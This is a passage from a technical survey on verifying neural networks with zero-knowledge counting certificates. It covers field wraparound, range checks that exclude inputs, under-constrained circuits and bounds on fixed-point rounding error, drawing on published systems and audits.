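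Polynomial activations make the problem much worse. If a network squares its values instead of applying a ReLU, each activation doubles the number of bits in the scale. With $s = 16$, the first layer's weights raise the scale to 32 bits, and squaring raises it to 64. The second layer raises it to 80 and then 160 bits, and the third to 176 and then 352.

*Bionetta* remedies this with a "precision cut", which shifts a number right to drop its lowest bits. The example in *Bionetta* is $x^5$ with $s = 80$ in the BN254 field. The fifth power would have a scale of 400 bits, so the circuit computes $x^3$ with a scale of 240 bits, cuts it to 80, multiplies by $x^2$ to get back to 240, and cuts to 80 again.

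This works for the report's input, 0.2, but the cuts control only the scale, and the value itself must also fit in the field. For $x = 7$, the true result is 16,807, but with a scale of 240 bits the field can hold values only up to about 12,388 before they wrap around. The circuit would therefore return about 4,419 (16,807 − 12,388), a positive number that looks normal. Positive inputs are safe only up to about 6.06, where $x^5$ reaches 8,192 and is read as negative under the report's sign convention.

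In a ReLU network, each ReLU takes $b + 1 = 255$ constraints with or without the cut, because the circuit already splits the number into $b = 254$ bits to find its sign and can leave out the lowest ones when it puts the number back together. *Bionetta* gives this as a reason to prefer ReLU to polynomial activations, which seem at first to need fewer constraints but then require separate cuts.

An earlier system avoided the problem by using a very large field and rescaling after every layer. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presented the first proof of a network's output at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. The network's weights and activations had 8 bits and its intermediate results up to 32, while the field had 254 bits, so wraparound was not a practical concern,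 but most of each field element went unused.

After each layer, the circuit approximated the layer's floating-point scale factor by multiplying the output by a whole number $a$ and dividing by another, $b$. It then clipped the result to the range from 0 to 255. This clipping served as the ReLU and also capped the value, so every layer received 8-bit inputs. The proof system checked this step by looking up each input-output pair in a precomputed table. The most accurate network that Kang and colleagues tested had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.2% of images. A proof for one image took 41 minutes to produce and 10 seconds to verify.

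### Wraparound in a 31-bit field

Solberg's much faster system has little margin against overflow. It proves that an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 64 layers, produced a given text. It handles a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The dot products in its ordinary layers have up to $2^{15}$ terms and can reach $2^{29}$. The denominators in its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, can reach $2^{30}$. Some other attention sums would become too large when the text is long, so the system splits them into blocks of 4,096 positions and rounds each block's result before adding it to the others.

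Solberg proves that these precautions suffice. The encoding's range checks ensure that both sides of every equation are smaller than $p$ in size, so an equation holds modulo $p$ exactly when it holds over the integers.

A normalisation step takes a sum of squares and shifts it left or right until it is between $2^{14}$ and $2^{16}$. One of the range checks prevents a dishonest prover from shifting 130,050 left by 14 bits. Because $130{,}050 \cdot 2^{14} = p + 32{,}767$, the result would wrap around to 32,767, which is in the permitted range, and the network would continue as if the sum of squares were about 2.

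Such coincidences are easy to find. In another step that can shift numbers to the left, a randomised search during development found values that wrapped around into the permitted range, and Solberg added a bound to exclude them. A counting certificate sums over all traces, so any trace that satisfies the equations only through wraparound would be included without a search and could inflate the count.

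A 31-bit prime $p$ is also too small to make the protocol's error probability acceptably low. Solberg therefore draws the sum-check challenges from an extension field with about $2^{124}$ elements, which contains the original field. This makes a false proof very unlikely to pass, but the network's values can still wrap around at $p$, because adding 1 to itself $p$ times gives 0 in the extension field too.

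### One number or one bit per field element

The encodings above first combine the bits of a grid input into numbers, then represent each later value as a single field element. A bit-level encoding instead keeps all values as separate bits and rebuilds the machine's arithmetic from logic gates. For example, to add two bits $a$ and $b$ and a carry $c$, it computes a sum bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and a new carry, $ab + ac + bc - 2abc$.

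Every value in a bit-level encoding is 0 or 1, so nothing inside the network can wrap around modulo any prime $p$. Only the count and the protocol's error probability depend on the size of the field.

The encoder can also reproduce the overflow rule of a particular machine. Signed 8-bit integers go up to 127, so 100 + 50 overflows. A machine that wraps drops the top carry and gets −106, while one that saturates stops at 127. With wrapping, the order of the additions doesn't affect the final result, so 100 + 50 − 60 and 100 − 60 + 50 both give 90. Under saturation, the first gives 67 and the second gives 90, so an exact encoding has to add the numbers in the same order as the machine.

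This exactness can hide an overflow when the field is larger than the machine's registers. Suppose a chip adds products of 8-bit integers in a 16-bit accumulator, which holds values up to 32,767. Three products of 127 × 127 add up to 48,387, which overflows the accumulator but fits in a 31-bit field. A number-level certificate would then miss any violation that the overflow causes. If the network's weights satisfy the bound in *A2Q* for 16 bits, this overflow can't happen, and both encodings give the same dot product as the chip.

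Working with bits makes the encoding larger. A straightforward circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs 64 ANDs and about 56 one-bit adders. A dot product with 1,024 terms needs about 80,000 of these adders in total, and an encoding that keeps the degree low adds their outputs to the trace. With one number per field element, the same dot product is a single expression and adds nothing to the trace until the network rounds it or applies a ReLU.

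Practical systems therefore mostly compute with numbers and switch to bits or lookup tables where they need a sign or a rounded value. How often they switch has a large effect on the number of constraints. *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) rescales every product separately and splits the result into bits each time. One of its image networks, with about 406,000 parameters, needs 5.4 million constraints. *JSTprove* also assumes that all products stay within a stated interval, and warns that the parameters must rule out wraparound modulo $p$.

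Saturation can be handled without a full bit-level encoding. Solberg includes it in the function that the system proves. The running totals that pass from layer to layer stop at $-2^{23}$ and $2^{23} - 1$, and an extra value of −1, 0 or 1 in the trace records whether a total hit the lower limit, neither limit or the upper limit. This takes much less computation than simulating every adder, but it describes the deployed program only if that program saturates at the same points.

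### Ranges measured on data and ranges proved for every input

All these bounds depend on how large the activations can get, which designers often estimate from typical values. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving the outputs of language models, uses different number formats for different operations. The format for normalised activations covers −1 to 1 with 15 fractional bits, while the format for some scores covers −8 to 8 with 11. The format for sums of squares covers 0 to 64, so the sum for 65 entries of size 1 would exceed it. Whether a sum can get that large depends on the network and its inputs.

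In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such ranges come from sample data. They studied homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a network on encrypted inputs without decrypting them. This encryption doesn't prove anything about the network, but its arithmetic can also wrap around. The popular CKKS scheme works with scaled integers modulo a large number $Q$, and values wrap around once they reach $Q/2$.

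The scheme has no direct way to compute a ReLU, so designers replace each activation with a polynomial that is accurate over a chosen range. They usually run the network on sample data and set the range from the values they see, sometimes adding a margin. Outside the range the polynomial grows very quickly, later layers amplify the error, and the numbers can wrap around. The server can't detect this, because it handles only encrypted values.

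Kern and colleagues set the ranges on one dataset and looked for overflows on another, or on the other half of the same one. They also used an optimisation method to search for small changes to the inputs (rotations, shifts and noise for images) that push values out of range. The table shows how often they found overflows in networks with sampled ranges, and each network's accuracy with sampled and with proved ranges.

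| Network and test data | Overflows, unchanged inputs | Overflows, slightly changed inputs | Accuracy, sampled ranges | Accuracy, proved ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records (HELOC) | 0% | 0.05% | 71.86% | 71.86% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST network, USPS images) | 5.18% | 12.30% | 97.80% | 97.80% |
| Small photo classifier (CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-10.1 images) | 0% | 0.10% | 69.54% | 69.50% |
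| Larger photo classifier (same data) | 0% | 46.70% | 77.28% | 75.13% |

The result for the handwritten digits is the most worrying, because nobody had to tamper with the images. A network whose ranges were set using one collection of digits failed on about one in twenty images from another. The larger photo classifier had no overflows on unchanged test images, so anyone relying on ordinary testing would have thought its ranges were safe. Kern and colleagues also ran some of the digit images through the actual encrypted computation, and every out-of-range value led to a wrong result.

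Their fix replaces the sampled ranges with proved ones. For each neuron, a neural network verifier called α-CROWN computes an interval that contains that neuron's value on every permitted input. The calculation allows for the polynomials' errors in earlier layers, and each polynomial is then fitted to its neuron's interval. Neuron values in the resulting networks can't leave their ranges on any permitted input, and the tests found no overflows.

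Proved ranges are wider than sampled ones, which makes the polynomials less accurate. Networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, lose less accuracy because polynomials approximate smooth functions better. Even the GELU version of the larger photo classifier had a proved error bound of 18.6, although its outputs on the sample data ranged only from −14.7 to 20.3. The guarantee against overflow holds for this network, but the error bound is too loose to show that the encrypted network chooses the same labels as the original. Kern and colleagues expect looser bounds in deeper networks, and their error bounds do not include encryption noise.

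A counting certificate with a large prime may not need such tight ranges. Suppose the inputs have absolute value at most 1, there are no biases, and the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most 10. Each layer then increases the largest possible value by at most a factor of 10, apart from rounding, so after 20 layers no value exceeds about $10^{20}$, or $2^{66.4}$. With $s = 16$ and rescaling after every layer, the scale adds another 32 bits to products before rescaling, for a total of about 99 bits. Any 128-bit prime is large enough for that, and the verifier can confirm this from the public weights with simple arithmetic.

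In a 31-bit field, the same estimate is useless after a few layers, so the encoding has to enforce its ranges on each input. Solberg's system sets many of its scales from a 1,024-token sample text, and widens some of them after running every token in the vocabulary at the first position. If an input still pushes certain values out of range, the function has no defined output and an honest prover stops, so a user making a single request gets no proof. In a count over a whole grid, such an input has no valid trace, so it adds nothing to the sum even if the deployed network violates the property there.

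## Range checks and the inputs that a count can leave out

The sum includes an input only if it has a valid trace, which depends largely on the range checks that force intermediate values into stated intervals. An encoder can't simply drop these checks, because without them the field equations for division and ReLU have wrong solutions.

### Why division and ReLU need extra variables

To rescale a dot product $v$, the fixed-point network divides it by a constant $B$ and drops the fraction. Division in a field gives a different answer. Modulo 97, 59 divided by 16 is 34, because 34 × 16 = 544, which leaves a remainder of 59, but the network needs 3. As in the multiplication of 0.3 by 0.7, the trace therefore holds a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ with

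$$v = qB + r, \qquad 0 \le r < B.$$

For $v = 59$ and $B = 16$, the equation $v = Bq + r$ has only one integer solution with $r$ between 0 and 15, which is $q = 3$, $r = 11$. Modulo 97 and without range checks, it has 97 solutions, one for each value of $r$. Restricting $r$ to 0–15 still leaves 16, including $q = 34$, $r = 0$, so the quotient needs a range check too. If $q$ is between 0 and 5, then $16q + r$ is at most 95 and can't wrap around, and only the correct pair remains.

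thogiti (2025), in *Ensuring Correct Integer Division in Circom*, warns programmers about these extra solutions in a common language for writing proof circuits, and recommends bounding the quotient. *When L = D + pQ Is Not Enough* describes the same gap in proofs that simulate one field inside another. If the quotient has no bound, the prover can solve the equation for it, so the equation alone doesn't establish an integer division.

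No range for the quotient $q$ gives each of the 97 field elements exactly one pair, because the number of pairs is a multiple of 16 and 97 is not. If $q$ has three bits, it can go up to 7, and the value 3 gets two pairs, (0, 3) and (6, 4), because 6 × 16 + 4 = 100, which equals 3 modulo 97. If $q$ is limited to 0 through 5, the value 96 gets no pair. Choosing the range therefore requires knowing in advance which values $v$ can take, for example from bounds on the weights.

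ReLU depends on the sign of its input, but elements of a finite field have no sign. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which extra bits and range checks establish the sign and a simple equation links the output to the input. One version uses a bit $b$, sets the output to $bx$, and requires $(2b-1)x$ to lie between 0 and some limit below $p/2$. A positive $x$ forces $b = 1$ and a negative $x$ forces $b = 0$. If $x = 0$, both values of $b$ pass, so the input has two valid traces, although the output is 0 in both.

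Lookup tables, such as the one Kang and colleagues use for the clipped ReLU, can replace many of these equations. A value outside the table has no matching row, so each table also acts as a range check on its input. Kang and colleagues make theirs large enough for all the values that can occur.

In a counting certificate, the trace consists of bits, so some range checks are automatic. For example, a four-bit remainder can only be between 0 and 15. The number of bits the encoder gives a value therefore acts as a range check, and that number can be too small.

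### Missing constraints in existing proof systems

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 vulnerabilities, reported from 2018 to 2024, in systems that use SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation on a particular input is correct. Of these, 99 were in circuits, the systems of equations that encode the computation. Constraints were missing or too weak in 95 of the 99, and too strong in only one. The first countermeasure the paper lists is to add the missing constraints, particularly range checks.

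Several documented cases involve division. Zellic's *Unconstrained arithmetic operations*, an audit finding about the proof system Brevis, describes code that computed the quotient and remainder correctly but constrained them only by $a = qb + r$, so a dishonest prover could substitute other values. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Block and Delta Layers* reports a range check that let the remainder equal the divisor, and rates the error high severity.

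RISC Zero, a system for proving that general programs ran correctly, had a related problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54873* (2025), its circuit allowed two results for some signed divisions, only one of them valid. The automated tool Picus found the error. NVD's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail* records another missing constraint in RISC Zero that affected many instructions, including division and remainder. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes circomlib-ml, a commonly cited library for machine-learning circuits, as under-constrained because its components omit checks that a secure proof needs.

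### Why a certificate fails in the opposite direction

Let $C(x, w)$ be 1 if $w$ is a valid trace for the input $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $U(x, w)$ be 1 if the output in that trace violates the property. A proof of one inference shows that, for a given $x$, *some* valid trace leads to the claimed output. A counting certificate for zero shows that

$$\sum_x \sum_w C(x,w)\,U(x,w) = 0.$$

If the prime or random weights rule out a false zero, this means that *every* valid trace has a safe output.

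Removing a constraint can only add valid traces. In a proof of one inference, a dishonest prover can then use a forged trace to prove a false output. In a certificate, a forged trace may add a false violation to the count, but it can't remove a real one, because the true trace is still valid.

Adding a constraint can only remove valid traces. If a single inference loses its trace, the honest prover can't produce a proof, and the user notices. When a violating input loses its trace, the only effect is that the certificate's sum has one fewer nonzero term. This follows from the definitions for any network or proof system.

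| | Constraints too weak | Constraints too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of one inference | A forged trace can pass | An honest prover may be unable to produce a proof |
| Certificate of zero violations | The count may include false violations | The count may omit real violations |

Existing work on circuit security therefore gives little protection against excessive constraints, the error that matters most here. Chaliasos and colleagues treat them as a cause of denial of service and found only one case in 99. They may be more common than that, because the study drew mainly on critical and high-impact audit findings, and auditors would seldom give such a rating to a fault that only blocks honest provers.

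*AC4* (2024) calls a circuit over-constrained only if no input has a valid output, so its definition doesn't cover a circuit that rejects half its inputs. *zkFuzz* (2025) uses a more suitable test, which compares the input-output pairs the program produces with those the constraints allow. But it is a fuzzer, which tries many inputs in search of a failure, so it can find an excluded input but can't prove that there are none.

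### Eight violations and a count of zero

A small network takes a whole number $k$ from 0 to 15 and outputs $20k$. Outputs of 150 or more are unsafe. The encoder assumes that outputs fit in a signed 8-bit integer and adds a range check for −128 to 127. The prime is 1009, so no value wraps around.

| Input $k$ | Output $20k$ | Violates the property? | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 to 120 | No | 1 each |
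| 7 | 140 | No | 0 |
| 8 to 15 | 160 to 300 | Yes | 0 |

Eight of the 16 inputs violate the property, but none of them has a valid trace, so the count is 0. Neither a larger prime nor random weights would change the count, because every term of the sum is 0. The encoding would give a count of 0 for any network, since no output can be both at most 127 and at least 150.

This contradiction is easy to spot because the range check and the property concern the same number. But in a deep network, the range check that excludes an input may be many layers before the output. If the encoder chose the ranges from typical data, the excluded inputs are those with unusual activations, and these inputs seem more likely than average to make the network misbehave.

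### Counting inputs without a trace as violations

One repair is to turn the range check into a flag. The encoder writes the output $v$ as

$$v + 128 = 256h + \ell,$$

where $h$ is one bit and $\ell$ has eight. The output is within the 8-bit range exactly when $h = 0$. All 16 inputs now have a valid trace, because $v + 128$ is at most 428 and the nine bits can represent numbers up to 511. The indicator marks an input as a violation if $h = 1$ or $v \ge 150$.

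The count is now 9, made up of the eight real violations and $k = 7$, whose output of 140 is safe but out of range. A certificate of zero would therefore be impossible, as it should be. The nine bits are still a range check, but no input can fail it. For a larger network, the encoder can often prove this from the public weights.

### Counting the valid traces

The other repair keeps the encoding and adds a second certificate, which shows that there are $2^m$ valid input-trace pairs. If each input has at most one valid trace, this total means that every input has exactly one. The example has 7 valid pairs instead of 16, so an honest prover couldn't produce this certificate.

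The total alone isn't enough. Suppose the network goes on to divide $20k$ by 20, and quotients of 8 or more are unsafe, so the same eight inputs violate the property. The encoder gives the quotient three bits and makes the mistake that zkSecurity found, allowing the remainder to equal the divisor. The valid traces are then:

- for $k = 0$, only the pair $(q, r) = (0, 0)$
- for each $k$ from 1 to 7, the correct pair $(k, 0)$ and the wrong pair $(k-1, 20)$
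- for $k = 8$, only the wrong pair (7, 20)
- for $k$ from 9 to 15, none

The total is 1 + 14 + 1 = 16, which is the number of inputs. The violation count is 0 because no trace has a quotient above 7. Both counts are what they would be if every input satisfied the property, although half the inputs violate it.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem in translating networks into logical formulas to estimate how many inputs have a given property. The translation must satisfy equi-witnessability, which means that every solution of the original problem extends to a solution of the formula, and every solution of the formula comes from a solution of the original problem. A range check that is too narrow violates the first requirement.

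Baluta and colleagues' method counts each input only once, however many solutions the formula has for it. Sum-check counts every input-trace pair, so it also requires each input's trace to be unique. Their encoding is for binarized networks, whose internal weights and activations are all 1 or −1. Its traces are unique because the input determines every intermediate value.

Many circuits that are good enough for proving one inference allow more than one valid trace for the same input. In an example from Xue and colleagues, based on the framework ezkl, the circuit writes a ReLU output as a sign, 1 or −1, times a number made of digits. The constraints allow either sign when the output is zero. ReLU outputs are often zero, and an input that produces ten zeros would have $2^{10} = 1024$ valid traces.

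The standard test for whether $x$ is zero, which *zkFuzz* uses as an example of a correct circuit, has a similar ambiguity. It takes a helper value $h$, sets $y = 1 - xh$ and requires $xy = 0$. If $x = 0$, then $y = 1$ for every value of $h$. For a counting certificate, the encoder has to add constraints that fix helper values like $h$.

The random weights from the certificate of zero offer a better check than the plain total. Let $t_x$ be the number of valid traces for the input $x$. The prover uses sum-check to show that

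$$\sum_x \chi_x(r) \sum_w C(x,w) = 1$$

at a random point $r$. As before, the left side is a polynomial in $r$, and here its value at each grid input $x$ is $t_x$. If every $t_x$ is 1, the equation holds everywhere. If any $t_x$ differs from 1 modulo $p$, it holds with probability at most $m/p$. In the faulty division example, inputs with two traces no longer make up for inputs with none, and with $p = 1009$ the false claim would hold at no more than about 0.4% of the random points.

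An accepted run shows that every input has a valid trace, but not necessarily the right one. If the encoder required remainders from 1 to 20 and allowed quotients from −1 to 14, every $k$ would have exactly one trace, with the wrong quotient $k - 1$. The count would then leave out the violation at $k = 8$. The encoder must therefore prove, step by step through the network, that the constraints allow only the true intermediate values. This proof also shows that no input has more than one trace. Weak constraints become a danger again once the certificate relies on the number of traces.

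### Which checks are redundant

Range checks take up a large part of machine-learning circuits, so engineers have reason to remove them. Xue and colleagues studied circuits from two frameworks, ezkl and zkml, that compile trained networks into constraints. Both build a circuit from ready-made components, each with all the checks it would need on its own. Once the components are connected, many of these checks repeat what other constraints already guarantee.

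Xue and colleagues call the removal of a set of checks safe if the remaining constraints together imply every removed check, so that the set of valid assignments stays the same. Testing each check separately isn't enough. Suppose $x + y = 10$ and range checks restrict both $x$ and $y$ to 0–10. Either range check follows from the other and the equation, but removing both would allow $x = -5$ and $y = 15$.

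The tool first derives an interval for each variable and any bits it can determine, and discards conclusions that wraparound could make false. It records which constraints and earlier facts led to each result. It then removes range checks one at a time, and only if it can still derive, without circular reasoning, what the check enforced. In the example, it removes the check on $x$ and keeps the one on $y$.

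Across 13 circuits, the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average. The largest reduction, 48.7%, was in a 76,100-constraint zkml circuit for an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences. The tool removed 22.8% of the 25.3 million constraints in the largest circuit, an ezkl version of the image classifier MobileNet-v2. Proving time fell by a third on average, but by only 4.1% for MobileNet-v2. On five smaller circuits, existing optimisers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints.

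There is good evidence that the removals are safe. Xue and colleagues checked the main argument in the proof assistant Rocq, and in about 360 billion tests with deliberately altered values, the reduced circuit never accepted a case that the original rejected. On a circuit with 116 constraints, an exact solver took 11.4 hours to remove the same checks that the tool had found in 0.06 seconds.

A safe removal doesn't change which traces are valid, so the numbers of violations and traces stay the same. The tool's final clean-up needs more care because it deletes constraints on helper variables that no longer affect the inputs or outputs. If such a variable stayed in the trace without its constraints, it would multiply the number of traces.

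The analysis can't show that the remaining checks are wide enough. In one example, a ReLU component limits a value $z$ to at most 10, and the next layer limits it to at most 5. The tool removes the limit of 10 because every valid trace satisfies the limit of 5. But an input that makes $z$ equal to 7 would have no valid trace before or after the removal.

To show that the limit of 5 excludes no input, an analysis must calculate forward from the permitted inputs, as Kern and colleagues do for their proved ranges, without assuming the limit. This calculation requires the weights. Xue and colleagues' tool treats them as unknown, but the verifier of a counting certificate for a published network has them. If the calculated interval for $z$ lies within 0–5, the check excludes no input. Otherwise, the encoder can widen the range, turn the check into a flag, or certify that every input has a valid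 trace.

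## Rounding error between the fixed-point network and the real-valued one

If nothing overflows and every grid input has exactly one trace, the correct one, then a certified count of zero means the fixed-point network is safe at every grid input. The real-valued network's outputs differ slightly, so a property can hold for one network and fail for the other at the same input.

### How the error grows from layer to layer

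Let $e_i$ be the largest difference between the two networks in any value after layer $i$. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each of these values by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the products. Even if all the differences have the worst possible signs, the two sums differ by at most $e_i \sum_j |w_j|$. The fixed-point network then rounds its sum to the nearest multiple of $2^{-s}$, which moves it by at most half a unit, or $2^{-(s+1)}$. The ReLU can't increase the difference, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Let $R_i$ be the largest absolute row sum of layer $i$, which is the largest total $\sum_j |w_j|$ for any neuron in the layer. Then

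$$e_i \le R_i\, e_{i-1} + 2^{-(s+1)}.$$

For example, take three layers with row sums of 4 and $s = 8$, and suppose that all weights, biases and inputs are exact in this format. In units of $2^{-9}$, the errors after the first, second and third layers are at most 1, 4 · 1 + 1 = 5 and 4 · 5 + 1 = 21. Each output is therefore off by at most about 0.041, and the difference between two outputs, which decides between two labels, by at most about 0.082.

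This bound depends only on the weights, so the verifier can compute it in one pass and use it at every grid input. It grows quickly with depth, and with ten such layers it is 349,525 half-units, or about 683, which is too large to be useful. Each extra layer loses about two bits of precision, but with $s = 22$ the difference between two outputs is again off by at most 0.083. If the deployed program uses floating-point numbers, the fixed-point network is used only for the certificate, so the encoder can choose $s = 22$. Products then have a scale of 44 bits, which fits easily in a 128-bit field.

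Real weights are seldom exact multiples of $2^{-s}$. If $\tilde W$ and $\tilde x$ are the rounded versions of the weights $W$ and the values $x$, then

$$\tilde W \tilde x - W x = \tilde W(\tilde x - x) + (\tilde W - W)\,x.$$

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) is a tool that applies this identity at every layer to bound the effect of quantization, the conversion of a network to low-precision numbers. The first term on the right is the old error times the rounded weights, as before. The second term is new. If a neuron has $k$ inputs of size at most $A$, and each weight is off by at most half a unit, this term adds at most $kA$ half-units.

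Suppose each neuron in the three-layer example has 64 inputs, none larger than 1. The error bounds grow to 65, 325 and 1,365 half-units, so the final bound is 2.67 instead of 0.041. The verifier can tighten these bounds by adding up the actual weight differences, which average about half the maximum. The encoder can also define the real-valued network as the one with the rounded weights. This removes the extra term here, but the term returns when someone compares that network with a deployed program that uses the original weights.

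The way inputs are encoded can matter as much as rounding inside the network. Image software often divides an 8-bit pixel value by 255, so that white becomes 1, while a fixed-point network with eight fractional bits represents the same pixel as 255/256. This mismatch is two half-units, but three layers with row sums of 4 multiply it by 64. The error bound rises from 21 to 149 half-units, or 0.29, and most of it comes from the input mismatch.

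### Rounding down

A division with a remainder between 0 and $B - 1$ rounds down instead of to the nearest value. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) also uses rounding down to define the layers of a quantised network. Rounding down can lower a value by almost a full unit, so the recurrence must add $2^{-s}$ per layer instead of half that. In the example, the bounds double to 0.082 for one output and 0.164 for the difference between two.

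Doubling is often too pessimistic, because all the rounding errors now have the same sign. Suppose each neuron's positive weights add up to 2 and its negative weights to −2. After the first layer, every error is between −1 and 0 units. In the second layer, errors passed through negative weights partly cancel those passed through positive ones, so the range is −3 to 2. After the third layer the range is −11 to 10 units of $2^{-8}$, so each output is off by at most 0.043, almost as little as with rounding to nearest. If all the weights are positive and add up to 4, nothing cancels and the range is −21 to 0.

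An encoder can also add $B/2$ to each dot product before dividing, which turns rounding down into rounding to nearest. The rule it uses has to match that of the intended network. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) describes a network that rounds towards zero but implements the rounding as an arithmetic shift, which rounds down. Halving −5 gives −2 when rounding towards zero and −3 when rounding down.

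### A margin that covers the error

Many safety properties require one output to exceed another. The margin is the first output minus the second. Let $E$ be a bound on the rounding error in the margin. If the fixed-point network's margin at a grid input is larger than $E$, the real-valued network's margin at that input is positive, so the property holds there for both networks.

With $E = 0.082$, fixed-point scores of 3.25 and 3.125 must have the same order in the real-valued network, because they differ by 0.125, which is more than $E$. Scores of 3.25 and 3.1875 differ by only 0.0625, so the real-valued network might reverse their order.

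A counting certificate can include this rule by changing only the constant in its comparison. In the example, $E$ is 21 units of $2^{-8}$, so the violation indicator marks an input unless the integer scores differ by at least 22. A count of zero then proves that the real-valued network is safe at every grid input, but not at the inputs in between.

A nonzero count is no longer the exact number of violations, because it includes inputs that are safe by a small margin. Two certificates can bound the real-valued network's true number of violations on the grid. Counting the inputs with a fixed-point margin of at most $E$ gives an upper limit, and counting those with a margin of at most $-E$ gives a lower limit.

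*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also converts a bound on fixed-point error into a tolerance, in a system for proving how a language model was trained. Its proofs accept any training step within the tolerance of the exact one, so a larger tolerance lets more computations pass, whereas a larger $E$ in a counting certificate lets fewer networks pass. Overestimating the error may therefore prevent an encoder from certifying a safe network, but it can't cause an unsafe one to be certified.

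### Properties that come and go with the number of bits

Without a sufficient margin, safety of the fixed-point network doesn't imply safety of the real-valued one, or the reverse. A small example from Giacobbe and colleagues shows why. The network halves its input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 3/2, and after each step it drops the bits that don't fit. For an input of 3/2 it computes:

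| Fractional bits | After halving | After subtracting from 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| No rounding | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If the output must exceed 0.3, the network satisfies the property with one bit, violates it with two and satisfies it again with three. Requiring the output to stay below 0.3 reverses all three results. The output is 1/8 too high with one bit, because the error from the first step changes sign in the subtraction, and 1/8 too low with two. Rounding to nearest can cause the same alternation, since it turns 5/16 into 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 with one, two and three bits.

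Giacobbe and colleagues found such reversals in practice too. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier with 890 neurons at 6 to 10 bits, and compared their exact method with a verifier for real-valued networks and a gradient-based search for attacks. Both alternatives sometimes gave wrong answers about the quantised network, more often at lower precision. The network also needed more bits to be acceptably robust than its accuracy suggested.

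Zhang and colleagues later found that their computed error ranges narrow as the number of bits grows. The recurrence has the same property, because each extra bit halves the rounding term. But a narrower range doesn't determine where in it the error at a particular input falls, so the network can still gain or lose robustness at that input as bits are added, until the range is smaller than the margin.

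Researchers have also deliberately built networks that behave differently before and after quantization.

### Measuring the difference over many inputs

The recurrence takes the worst case at every layer, so it usually overstates the error. QEBVerif, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to compute tighter bounds over all quantised inputs within a given distance of a chosen one. These inputs are grid points, so the result is the kind of bound a counting certificate requires.

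QEBVerif computes a range for the difference between the two networks, layer by layer. At each neuron it also uses the ranges of the two networks' values. For example, if both networks are certain to output 0 there, the difference is 0 whatever it was before. If the final range is narrow enough, the tool stops. Otherwise it describes both networks exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes this to a solver, which can in principle always settle the question but may take a long time.

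The paper illustrates the calculation with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The weights and hidden values have two fractional bits, and the region contains 49 inputs. That is few enough to run both networks on every input and compare the true error with the bounds:

| Method | Range for the fixed-point output minus the real-valued output |
|---|---|
| Bound each network's output separately, then subtract | −0.354 to 0.330 |
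| Layer-by-layer recurrence with rounded weights and inputs | −0.326 to 0.326 |
| QEBVerif without the solver | −0.245 to 0.118 |
| Running both networks on all 49 inputs | −0.152 to 0.002 |

The largest error is at input (6, 8), where the real-valued network outputs 0.215 and the fixed-point network outputs 0.0625. QEBVerif's range is about half as wide as the recurrence's, but still more than twice as wide as the true range. Zhang and colleagues tested QEBVerif on networks for the ACAS Xu aircraft system and for handwritten digits, with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits for weights and activations.

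Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, compute the required margin directly. Their tool, CoMPAQt, looks for the input on which the quantised network is most confident in a label that the original network would not choose. Confidence is the gap between the two highest scores. Whenever the quantised network's confidence is above this maximum, both networks must choose the same label. CoMPAQt calculates a separate threshold for each label, valid for all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. Its model of the original network uses real numbers, so floating-point error needs separate treatment.

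Rounding makes this search difficult. An ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces, which one binary variable can describe. Rounding to $b$ bits turns it into a staircase of up to $2^b$ steps, which takes $b + 2$ binary variables per neuron. CoMPAQt replaces the staircase with a narrow parallelogram that extends half a step above and below it, which takes only one or two. Where a value might exceed the top of its range, the tool sometimes saves another variable by using a trapezoid. Both shapes contain every point of the staircase, so the threshold can come out too high but never too low.

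CoMPAQt also links each neuron to its counterpart in the other network by bounding the difference between their values. For a 16-bit version of one credit-scoring network, the solver reached a threshold of 0.23 in about 28 minutes with the links and shapes, but was still at 5.54 after an hour and a half without them.

The thresholds below are for networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Each percentage is the share of test inputs on which the quantised network's confidence is above the threshold.

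| Task | 8 bits | 12 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 1.47 (64.1%) | 0.11 (96.3%) | 0.007 (99.7%) |
| Credit default | 0.93 (80.8%) | 0.08 (99.0%) | 0.005 (99.9%) |
| Handwritten digits | 1.85 (14.0%) | 0.16 (91.0%) | 0.012 (99.4%) |
| Credit default, with ranges cut by 20% | 1.14 (76.9%) | 0.29 (94.4%) | 0.23 (95.7%) |

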